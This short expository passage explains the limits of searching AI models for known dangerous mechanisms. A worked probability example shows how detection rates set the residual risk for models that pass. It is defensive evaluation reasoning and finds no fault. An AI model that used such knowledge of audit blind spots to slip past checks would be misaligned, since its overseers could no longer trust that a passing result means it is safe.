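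This reply works better for finding dangers than for ruling them out. If we find a known dangerous mechanism in a model, we have good reason to worry, but if we don't, the model may be safe or may produce the same dangerous behaviour in a way we haven't seen before. The less often our search misses a danger, the more reassuring it is when a model passes. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and our search never raises a false alarm. If it finds 80% of the dangerous models, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If it finds only 40% of them, the chance is about 6%. To estimate these detection rates, researchers have to test the search on models they already know are dangerous, and the rates may not hold for a model that acquired its dangerous behaviour through different training.
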